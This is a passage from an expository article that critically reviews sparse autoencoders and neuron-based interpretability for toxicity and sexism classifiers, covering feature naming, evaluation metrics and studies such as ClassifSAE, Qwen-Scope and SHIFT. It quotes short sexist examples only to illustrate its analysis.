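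The usual explanation was superposition. A network has to represent more properties than it has neurons, but any one text has only a few of them. It can therefore use a combination of neurons for each property, and the combinations can overlap without much confusion. If that is right, the meaningful units are directions across many neurons, which researchers have to find.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

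A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ at one layer into a list of feature values $z$. Its decoder adds the features back together to get an approximation of the original, $\hat h$:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

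Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and training adjusts all these numbers to make the reconstruction error, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, small. If every feature could be active at once, this would be easy and the features wouldn't have to mean anything, so a sparsity rule keeps most of them inactive. In a common version, $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

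For a small example, take a network with two neurons that reads three kinds of tweet. Insults give the activations (1, 0), football tweets (0, 1) and recipes (1, 1). The first neuron is active on insults and recipes, and the second on football and recipes, so neither has a single meaning. This autoencoder separates the three kinds:

$$z_1=\max(0,h_1-h_2)\qquad z_2=\max(0,h_2-h_1)\qquad z_3=\max(0,h_1+h_2-1)$$

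$$\hat h=z_1(1,0)+z_2(0,1)+z_3(1,1)$$

| Tweet | Activations | Feature values | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Football | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Recipe | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Savage insult | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | (3, 1) | 2 |
| Insult to a footballer | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The savage insult wrongly activates the recipe feature. Keeping only the largest value ($k=1$) fixes this, because the feature values become (2, 0, 0) and the error drops to zero.

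The insult to a footballer is a worse problem because the autoencoder reconstructs its activations, (1, 1), perfectly but uses the recipe feature. The insult and football features together would produce the same activations, but the sparsity rule favors one feature over two. That choice is usually right when recipes are common and insults to footballers are rare. It would often be wrong on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, which include many arguments about football commentators.

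Real autoencoders are much larger. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, trained one for every layer of seven models. Each autoencoder for Qwen3-8B rewrites 4,096 activations using about 65,000 features, of which at most $k$ (50 or 100) are active at a time. People choose the texts, the number of features and $k$, but they don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find.

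### Do neurons need untangling at all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped to find the cat-and-car neuron, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. He describes preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in which each neuron's positive and negative activations, which he calls its two poles, were examined separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

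He thinks most apparent mixtures come from neurons growing during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it a random mixture. The cat-and-car neuron has a similar explanation. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

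Others have tested parts of the idea. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most strongly active neurons for each word in one model. Keeping about 8% of the neurons raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. When inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 models, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 38% to 22% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, so anyone interpreting the largest model would have far more neurons to examine.

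*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) has the most important result for classifiers. It examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". With output taken into account, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

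The premise that neurons are too mixed to interpret looks much weaker than it did in 2023. Cammarata's 90% is a rough figure, and he says it depends on the chosen thresholds and on what counts as one thing. But it is no longer safe to assume that an autoencoder's features will be easier to interpret than the neurons.

The John neuron also suggests how a neuron could be "clean" and still be a problem in a sexism classifier. A hypothetical neuron might activate on insults to women and on any mention of football commentators, and push the classifier towards "sexist" in both cases. Its effect on the output is the same each time, but it responds to two different kinds of input, one of which is the football shortcut. Checking whether the classifier follows the right rule therefore requires looking at the inputs.

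### Training on the classifier's own texts

Most sparse autoencoders are trained on a huge, varied collection of text, and researchers then search thousands of features for the few that matter to their task. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) present ClassifSAE, which is trained only on the texts used to train the classifier under study. For each text, it uses only the activations at the position from which the classifier produces its answer.

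ClassifSAE adds two things to the ordinary autoencoder. The first is a small linear classifier, trained at the same time, which sees only a chosen subset of the features. From these it has to predict the label that the original classifier gave, not the one the annotators gave. This encourages the features that matter for the prediction to gather in the subset, while the others handle whatever else the reconstruction needs. The second addition is a penalty on any feature that is active in more than a set share of the texts, 10% in the experiments. Training minimises the weighted sum:

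$$\mathcal{L}=0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}}$$

At the end, the researchers throw away everything outside the subset, which leaves at most 20 features.

The penalty tends to make ClassifSAE split a common category like offensiveness into several narrower features, even if the classifier treats it as a single thing. If a third of the tweets in a collection are offensive, one feature for "offensive" would be active far more often than the limit allows. The split doesn't make the narrower features false, but they are weak evidence that the classifier divides offensiveness in the same way.

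Le Bail and colleagues judged the features on three qualities:

- Completeness: they replace the activations with the reconstruction, let the classifier finish its calculation, and count how many predictions stay the same.
- Causality: they set one feature to zero and count how many predictions change, among the texts where that feature was active.
- Interpretability: they check whether the texts that activate a feature resemble one another.

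Restricting the second measure to texts where the feature is active keeps a rare but decisive feature from looking unimportant. If a feature is active in 40 of 1,000 texts and removing it changes ten predictions, the rate is 25%, compared with 1% if all the texts were counted.

For interpretability, they use a separate model, a sentence encoder, which turns each text $s$ into a vector $e(s)$ so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $N$ texts that activate feature $j$:

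$$\text{ConceptSim}(j)=\frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<i'}\frac{e(s_i)\cdot e(s_{i'})}{\lVert e(s_i)\rVert\,\lVert e(s_{i'})\rVert}$$

No human ratings are involved. Le Bail and colleagues object that nobody can reproduce human ratings exactly, and that a language model's ratings depend on how the prompt is worded.

### What happened with offensive tweets

One of the study's four datasets consists of tweets labelled as offensive or not offensive. The table gives averages over seven classifiers, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. ICA is an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept learn concept directions in other ways, and HI-Concept's training rewards directions whose removal changes the prediction.

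| Method | Predictions recovered | Predictions changed by removing an active feature | ConceptSim | Tweets that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.6% | 2.5% | 0.208 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 92.9% | 0.3% | 0.217 | 33% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 6.6% | 0.205 | 53% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 94.4% | 7.8% | 0.208 | 26% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.5% | 9.3% | 0.236 | 9% |

ClassifSAE has the highest average causality here, but HI-Concept has the highest average across all four datasets. ClassifSAE's lead over the ordinary autoencoder is uncertain. The ordinary autoencoder's rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9% across the seven classifiers and was better than ClassifSAE's on three of them. Each figure comes from a single training run.

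The effects are also small. A typical ClassifSAE feature is active on about 9% of tweets, and removing it changes about 9% of those predictions, or about 1% of all predictions. The feature may matter little, or other features may compensate for its removal. Le Bail and colleagues tested this on a news classifier by removing the features for each class in groups of increasing size. With ClassifSAE, accuracy fell steadily as they removed more features. With the ordinary autoencoder, accuracy fell less at first and matched ClassifSAE's drop only once a whole group was gone, as one would expect if the ordinary autoencoder's features were near-copies of each other.

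The interpretability result is the least impressive of the three. Averaged over the four datasets, the texts ICA grouped together were hardly more alike than random pairs, so its score of 0.208 is roughly what a meaningless feature would get, and ClassifSAE's 0.236 is not much higher. On news articles, by contrast, ClassifSAE scored between 0.14 and 0.16, depending on the classifier, and ICA scored about 0.06.

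A likely reason is that ConceptSim mostly measures shared subject matter. News divides naturally into topics, but offensive tweets can be about very different subjects and are linked by contempt, which a sentence encoder may barely capture. A feature that picked out contempt for women in all its forms could get a low score, while one that picked out tweets about female football commentators would get a high one. The encoder would probably also rate "Women are stupid" and "My boss told me that women are stupid" as very similar. A feature can therefore get a good ConceptSim score even if it reflects the kind of shortcut that an inspection should uncover.

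Reading the features can uncover such shortcuts. For example, the news classifier labelled a report on an Olympic basketball game as world news. Two of the three active features were for sport. The third was for world events and activated strongly on "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency that often appears in foreign reporting. GPT-4 generated keywords for each feature from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, a method with its own problems. Le Bail and colleagues published these keywords for news and for positive and negative tweets, but not for offensive ones. Their results therefore show that an offensiveness classifier can be decomposed into sparse features, but not what it treats as offensive.

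### A toxicity detector that nobody has to name

The Qwen team skipped the naming altogether. They wanted to know whether features from a general-purpose autoencoder could serve as a toxicity classifier directly. For each language, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and counted a feature as firing on a text if it was active at any word. They then ranked the features by the difference between the two firing rates:

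$$\Delta_f=P(f\text{ fires}\mid\text{toxic})-P(f\text{ fires}\mid\text{clean})$$

A feature that fires on 1,400 of the 2,000 toxic texts and 100 of the 2,000 clean ones scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. The team kept the one to ten highest-scoring features at a layer and flagged a new text if any of them fired anywhere in it. They did not train a further classifier or weight the features.

On English, the best layer reached an F1 score above 0.90 in both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Using more than a very small number of features helped little. A tenth of the labelled texts was enough to reach about 99% of the full performance, averaged over 13 languages. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results slightly overstates the method's performance, but a layer chosen in advance by its largest $\Delta_f$ usually did about as well.

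The test sets were half toxic, which matters more because precision falls when toxic texts are rarer. If precision and recall are both 0.90 on 500 toxic and 500 clean texts, the detector catches 450 of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 50 clean ones, a false positive rate of 10%. On a platform where 1% of posts are abusive, the same rates would give 90 correct flags and 990 wrong ones in every 10,000 posts. Precision would be 0.08 and F1 about 0.15.

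*Qwen-Scope* tested features chosen on English texts on other languages. They worked well for Russian and French, and much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. A feature tied to one English word shouldn't transfer to Russian, so at least some of the features respond to something more general. A response to swearing in general would be enough to explain the transfer, though, and *Qwen-Scope* doesn't compare the detector with a multilingual list of swear words.

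The any-word rule also forces the detector to flag some sentences that only report an insult. Qwen models read from left to right, so the activations at a word depend only on that word and the ones before it. The activations at "stupid" are therefore the same in "Women are stupid, my boss told me" as in the plain insult "Women are stupid". If a toxicity feature fires there, the detector has to flag both sentences, whatever follows. If the sentence began with "My boss told me", the activations at "stupid" could differ. ClassifSAE avoids the problem, at least in principle, because it uses a position at which the model has already processed the whole text.

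The Qwen team describe the detector as interpretable because one can trace each decision to a feature, a layer and a word. This makes it easier to debug than a trained classifier, but it doesn't show what the feature stands for. The explanation "feature 20,417 fired at the word 'stupid'" would be perfectly faithful to the detector, which has no other parts, yet nearly useless to a moderator. The detector's notion of toxicity came from the annotators, whose labels determined which features the team kept.

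In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the more laborious approach of providing readable explanations for 1,758 safety-related features across four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. Here too, people had to choose the categories, and they did not include sexism.

### Would something simpler have done as well?

An F1 score of 0.90 is not enough to judge sparse autoencoders without scores for other methods on the same texts, and two studies from February 2025 seem to disagree about whether autoencoder features improve classification. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on these features for several safety-related tasks, including toxicity detection in several languages. The classifiers reached macro-F1 scores above 0.8 and outperformed those trained on word counts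 or on the model's own activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on features with classifiers trained on activations across more than a hundred datasets and found no consistent advantage for the features. They deliberately included conditions where features might be expected to help, such as few training examples or wrong labels.

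The encoder calculates feature values from the activations, so they can make the information in the activations easier to use but can't add to it. In the example of the autoencoder with three kinds of tweet, someone might want to flag insults and football tweets but not recipes or tweets that leave both neurons at zero. A linear classifier can do this from the feature values, because $z_1+z_2$ is 1 for the tweets to flag and 0 for the others. It can't do it from the two neurons, since it would have to accept (1, 0) and (0, 1) while rejecting (1, 1) and (0, 0). But a small neural network trained on the two neurons could also learn the rule, without an autoencoder.

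So the outcome depends on how strong the comparison methods are. Gallifant and colleagues compared the features with particular alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues started with a range of good methods, picked the best one for each dataset, and tested whether adding autoencoder features to the range improved the results. The features sometimes outperformed the other methods on a single dataset, but adding them didn't reliably improve the results overall.

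The way a method combines the words of a text can also make sparse autoencoder features seem to have an advantage. If the only slur in a long post is its third word, the activations at the last word may hardly reflect it. A feature that counts wherever it fires will catch the slur, and so will look better than a classifier that uses only the activations at the last word. Kantamneni and colleagues found such an advantage for features gathered from whole texts, but got similar results without an autoencoder when the competing classifier could use all the words too. Gallifant and colleagues also report that the way of combining words affected their scores a good deal, so this is plausibly part of the explanation.

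On present evidence, a team that only wants the most accurate toxicity classifier has little reason to train a sparse autoencoder. The case for training one depends on whether people can learn something from its features.

Individual neurons are now an alternative to sparse autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled training texts, using the examples that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their effect on the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

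Sparse autoencoders may also find features that don't reflect anything a classifier learned in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that they, like several other methods, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An untrained network still gives "stupid" different activations from "bus", so an autoencoder can find a feature for "stupid" in it. Before concluding that a classifier has learned a feature for insults, researchers should at least check that the same procedure doesn't find an equally good one in an untrained copy.

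### People looking at the features

Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to hate speech classifiers and deepfake detectors in *Towards Explaining Classification Models in Security with Sparse Autoencoders*. These models are usually smaller than the language models on which researchers have developed the method. Breuer, Linhardt and colleagues obtained meaningful explanations but also found what they call critical challenges. They concluded that the method won't be useful in security work until researchers address these challenges.

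*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that ranks features by the classification mistakes that go with them. In a hate speech classifier, for instance, a user could look for the features most often active when the classifier wrongly flags a harmless post. Five doctoral students each tried the tool for half an hour on a news classifier with 6,144 features, and some practical difficulties came up.

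The students liked the rankings, but some doubted the quality of the features. Some features had no clear meaning, and others didn't respond as expected to new test sentences. One reason is that the tool showed only a few words around the point where a feature was most active. The cause of the activation could be elsewhere in the text, so a student who typed those few words back in might get a different result.

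They also found features linked to many errors where the classifier's answer looked reasonable. They couldn't tell from the snippets alone whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Reading the full text would often settle that for a news article, but it might not for a post that half the annotators called sexist.

A person can also act on what the features seem to mean, for example with SHIFT, a method introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did.

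SHIFT first estimates how much each autoencoder feature contributes to the classifier's output and keeps those that contribute most. This left 67 features, few enough to inspect by hand. A person looked at the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, for example because they responded to words associated with women. The researchers set these 55 features to zero. In a further step, they retrained the classifier on the same one-sided biographies with those features still set to zero.

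They then tested it on a balanced set, with as many men as women in each profession. "Gender" in the table is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession the classifier did worst on.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
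| After removing features and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although the person who chose the features had no balanced data to go on. Removing random features instead changed almost nothing, so the improvement came from the choice of features. Removing neurons did less good, with 75.5% accuracy on profession, even though the researchers used balanced labels to pick them. (That result is for one tiny model, and says little about the large recent models in Cammarata's essay.)

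This result is better than FIND's with crowd workers, probably because the judge was one of the researchers, saw the features in context, and had a task that hardly anyone would disagree on.

Removing gender from a sexism classifier can stop it from detecting sexism. The hand-made classifier gives the insult a probability of 0.88 because the insult's word vectors add up to (1, 2, 0), where the 1 comes from "women". Someone who decided that a fair classifier should ignore gender, and set that number to zero, would leave (0, 2, 0). The first unit then gives $\max(0,\,0+2-2)=0$, and the probability falls to 0.12. "A stupid, stupid film" still gets 0.998. The edited classifier would no longer respond to gender, but it would flag the film review and miss the insult to women.

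## Feature names that fit the examples but not the feature

In the experiment on professors and nurses, a person judged 67 features by reading examples of each. Nobody could do that for an autoencoder with 65,000 features, so researchers now usually have a language model name them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. One model receives the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. A second model uses the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. The description scores higher when these predictions are more accurate.

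Feature names can be slightly off even in showcase examples. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod looked up a feature from Anthropic's 2023 autoencoder. According to its automatic description, the feature responds to physical actions and states "involving force or effort". The texts that activate it most include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared". Fluttering one's eyes shut takes little effort, and Grindrod suggests that the feature responds to verbs that involve body parts.

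### Twenty sexist texts

An invented feature shows how a larger mistake can arise. Suppose that 1,000 texts in a collection of 100,000 activate the feature, and that someone has read all of them:

| Activation | Texts | Sexist | Mention women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Strong | 180 | 130 | 178 |
| Medium | 300 | 100 | 290 |
| Weak | 500 | 50 | 462 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 950 |

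A model given only the 20 texts that activate the feature most strongly will probably name it "sexism". But of all the texts that activate the feature, only 30% are sexist, while 95% mention women.

"Mentions of women" is not a good name either. Suppose 10,000 texts in the collection mention women. Only 950 of them activate the feature, so someone who relied on this name would expect about ten times too many activations. Suppose also that the collection contains 400 sexist texts, all of which mention women. The two names then get these scores in tests where half the texts activate the feature and half don't:

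| Texts in the test | "Sexism" | "Mentions of women" |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 strongest, and random inactive texts | 100% | 95% |
| Random active texts, and random inactive texts | 65% | 93% |
| Random active texts, and inactive texts that mention women | 64% | 48% |

Each score is the share of texts for which the name correctly predicts whether the feature is active, so guessing would score 50%. "Sexism" scores higher when the test uses the strongest examples, and "mentions of women" scores higher when it uses all of them. When the inactive texts are also about women, "mentions of women" does no better than guessing. A third name, such as "generalisations about women", might score higher than both. It covers "Women are stupid" and "Women earn less than men", but not the text about the two women at the bus stop.

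The count of 300 sexist texts also depends on how whoever counted them defines sexism. Leaving out benevolent sexism would lower the count and change the score of the name "sexism". The name "mentions of women" hardly has this problem. If a language model both proposes the name and tests it, it applies its own definition of "sexist" at both steps, so the name could score well without matching any reader's definition.

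### A model that also decides what is toxic

A recent pipeline gives the language model a further job. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, wanted to find out which features their training data for a toxicity classifier failed to activate, so that they could generate texts to fill the gaps. Their autoencoder had 65,536 features, and they had GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, sort the relevant ones from the rest:

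1. It receives the ten snippets that activate a feature most, each at most 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).
2. It summarises what they have in common, or answers "Cannot Tell".
3. In a separate conversation, it checks the summary against the snippets.
4. Following a written guideline, it rates the feature's relevance to toxicity as "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". Only the features rated "No" count as irrelevant.

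One feature's top snippets were all the word "According", and the model answered "No". Another feature's snippets were mostly about cheating in school tests. The model wrote that they "clearly indicate a desire to engage in cheating behaviors" and answered "Yes", although one of the ten was about "multiple users simultaneously editing the same content". It is also doubtful whether a pupil's question about cheating is toxic. It wouldn't be under Perspective's definition, which is about rude comments. The researchers were looking for harmful intent in requests to a chatbot, and their guideline determined what counted as toxic for every feature.

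The name a feature is given can also depend on where the snippets come from. Li and colleagues took theirs from a collection that included prompts written to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, so many kinds of feature will have crime among their top snippets. The snippets for a feature summarised as robbery and burglary included "would be the easiest people to rob?" and part of a question about whether it is better to steal from a house or from somewhere else. These also fit the name "asking which option is best". In a collection of recipes, a feature of that kind would activate on questions about which flour to buy.

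Two graduate-level annotators checked a sample of 100 or 200 features (the paper gives both figures) that the model had rated relevant to toxicity. Both agreed with the model on 84% of them, but they saw the same top snippets in the same format as the model. Their agreement shows that people would summarise those snippets much as the model did. It can't show whether a feature also activates on unrelated text, such as mentions of flour. The check also left out features that the model had rated irrelevant.

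The pipeline raised the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve from 39.0 to 62.6, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the researchers generated training texts for the missing features. With randomly chosen features it rose only to 50.6, so the relevance ratings were useful. The individual names mattered less, since the score was still 58.9 when the researchers replaced a fifth of the summaries with those of other features. A name can therefore help generate varied training texts even if it is too inaccurate to support a claim about what the model has learned.

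### Novels, religion and violence

Two studies by the same two researchers made claims of that second kind. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontë sisters, and an autoencoder on each of the model's eight layers. They concluded that gender, family and marriage are consistently central to what the model learned. Marriage was closely tied to wealth and society but only weakly to love, which they say matches what literary scholars have written about the period.

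Mahran and Simbeck took their feature names from eleven concepts they chose themselves, such as "female", "marriage", "duty" and "scandal". They put together 665 short prompts and labelled each with every concept that applied. A feature got the name of the concept whose prompts activated it most reliably, plus a second name if another concept came close. Across the eight layers, 523 features got at least one name.

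A feature's name could only come from this list. A feature that responded to possessives such as "his" and "her", for instance, might have been named "family". The fit was also weak on average. Mahran and Simbeck measured it by average precision, which is 1 if every prompt with the concept activates the feature more strongly than every prompt without it. The mean for each layer was between 0.22 and 0.27. A random ranking would score roughly the share of prompts that have the concept, which would be at least 0.09 if the eleven concepts were equally common. A few features scored much higher, and the best one, for "male", reached 0.74.

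Some of the backbone may come from the labels. The prompt "His wife" is labeled marriage, female and male. A feature that responded only to the word "wife" could count as a link between gender and marriage, even though that link is part of the word's meaning. A model trained on newspapers or legal documents could have the same feature. To attribute the backbone to the novels, researchers would want to run the same prompts through a model trained on other texts. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their choice of concepts shaped the results, but they regard this as a strength because other researchers can choose concepts to suit their own questions.

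In the other study, *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) looked for links between religions and violence in five language models. They used existing autoencoders from Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features. They wrote about a dozen sentences for each of five religions, such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", and another dozen about violence-related terms such as "terrorist" and "bombing". They recorded the 20 features that each sentence activated most, and counted how many of these each religion's sentences shared with the violence sentences.

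Islam shared the most features with violence in all five models. In Gemma 2 2B, it shared 45, and the other religions shared 36 or 37. In the other models the lead was sometimes small, such as 12 against 10 or 11, or 28 against 27 for Judaism. Simbeck and Mahran report no test of statistical significance. They conclude that the models' representations of religion contain cultural stereotypes, with Islam linked to violence more than other religions.

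Language models may well associate Islam with terrorism, since earlier research found such associations in the text they write, but the shared features are weak evidence for it. Buddhism and terrorism had 37 features in common in Gemma 2 2B, so most of the overlap probably comes from the sentence frame "This is". The claim depends on the eight or nine additional features that Islam shared with terrorism, which could represent violence, but could also represent news reports or the Middle East.

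Simbeck and Mahran also searched the texts that most activated each religion's features for twelve words related to crime. Islam had the highest share in the three Gemma models (in one of them, 3.5% against 2.1% to 2.7% for the other religions), and Hinduism had the highest share in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. The words included "attack", "radical" and "shooting", so a report of a heart attack or of an attack on a mosque would count towards Islam's association with crime.

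Comparing many features with a few labels may also produce matches by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical remedy that gives each feature an artificial copy, which resembles it statistically but has no connection of its own to the label. Only features that predict the label clearly better than their copies pass. Of 512 features tested against positive and negative film reviews, 129 passed, with a target of at most one false discovery in ten. The other 383 may still carry information, despite the paper's claim that they don't, because a feature with a weak connection to the label can also fail. The test also doesn't protect against wrong names, since a feature for the word "wonderful" would pass whatever the researchers called it.

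### The same feature in other texts

Researchers found that names could fail in this way before they used autoencoders. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) compared the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT across several collections of text. A neuron's top sentences might have an obvious theme in one collection, which would suggest a name, but a quite different theme in another. Directions that combine several neurons had the same problem.

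This happens partly because any collection of texts covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. Suppose a feature responds to claims that one thing is better than another. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the texts that activate it most might say that men are better commentators than women, and "sexism" would seem a natural name. In restaurant reviews, they might say that one restaurant's pizza is better than another's. If a researcher looks only at the tweets, each new one that activates the feature will seem to confirm the name.

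Simbeck and Mahran cite this inconsistency as a weakness of earlier work on neurons, and present autoencoders as a remedy for neurons that respond to several things. But an autoencoder feature is still a direction that combines neurons, and the texts that activate it most still come from a particular collection.

### Names for features of untrained networks

Even a name that fits may not describe anything the network has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random weights, then named and scored the features automatically, as one would for a trained model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, reports that the average scores were similar for random and trained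 networks in several settings.

The names given to features of the random networks may be correct, since an untrained network can have a feature that responds to "stupid". But a high score doesn't show that the network acquired the feature in training. This matters most for studies that use features as evidence about the data, as *GPT and Prejudice* does.

### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

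Scores can also fail to show what a feature misses. A feature that activates only on insults to women may seem correctly named "insults to women", even if it is inactive on most such insults. Tian, Tian and Hu define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it activates on texts like its known examples.

A feature might seem insensitive only because its name was wrong, so the researchers measured sensitivity without using names. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts that activated it. They started with 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and still responded when the example texts were cut short.

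Most of these features did well. Of the 1,347 whose automatic descriptions scored at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Tian and colleagues nonetheless write that "many interpretable features" have poor sensitivity. The percentage might be different for the rarer and more complicated features that they left out. They also found that average sensitivity falls as autoencoders get larger.

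Human raters checked whether the new texts were similar enough to a feature's known examples. Without knowing where each text came from, they judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Some of these failures probably occur because a more specific feature activates instead. Because the sparsity rule favours using few features, a general feature for mathematics may stay inactive on texts about algebra if the autoencoder also has a feature for algebra. Similarly, a feature for insults to women might stay inactive on insults to female footballers if those have their own feature. Someone who switched off the general feature to test whether a classifier relies on insults to women would leave those cases unchanged, and might underestimate how much the classifier relies on such insults.

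### Reasoning, or the word "wait"?

Researchers have also named features after abstract abilities. Several studies called some features "reasoning features" because they are much more active when a language model works through a problem step by step than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether these features represent reasoning.

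The researchers ran the test in 22 configurations, each with a different combination of model, layer and collection of reasoning texts. In each one, they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that activate it most, such as three single words, into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. If the feature tracks reasoning, this shouldn't activate it much.

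In the main results, between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features in each configuration responded to the insertion of a few typical words, including those that responded only slightly. Between 23% and 66% showed a large effect, meaning an average rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For 248 of the features that didn't respond, Ma and colleagues used the model Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature detects and look for counterexamples. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning texts so that they should no longer activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it reached more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original examples, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below a twentieth of that level. The search ran for up to ten rounds, and none of the 248 features passed.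 Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems.

The standard was strict, because a good model given ten rounds might find a few counterexamples for almost any feature, even a feature for French text. Running the same search on features whose names nobody doubts would show how hard the test is to pass. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the models lack an internal representation of reasoning, since it could be spread over many features.

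They offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour typical words over abilities. Suppose reasoning texts share one cue, such as the word "wait", and otherwise differ in many small ways. In a simplified autoencoder whose feature directions are at right angles, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the total size of the feature values, the best value for feature $i$ is

$$z_i=\operatorname{sign}(h_i)\,\max\Bigl(0,\;|h_i|-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Bigr)$$

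where $h_i$ is the part of the activation that lies along the feature's direction. The penalty moves every value towards zero by the same amount, and small values disappear. Suppose the cue has size 1, and the rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with size 0.1 in each. The two parts are then equally large overall, because $100\times0.1^2=1^2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, the cue keeps a value of 0.7 and the other 100 values all become zero.

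The same might well be true of sexism. People can express contempt for women in countless ways, but the word "women" recurs in many of them, so an autoencoder could easily have a feature for the word and none for the contempt. To test a feature named "sexism", one could insert "women" and "stupid" into a weather report, and rewrite "Women are stupid" as "I've yet to meet a girl with a brain". Someone would again have to judge whether the paraphrase is still sexist.

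### Better names and better tests

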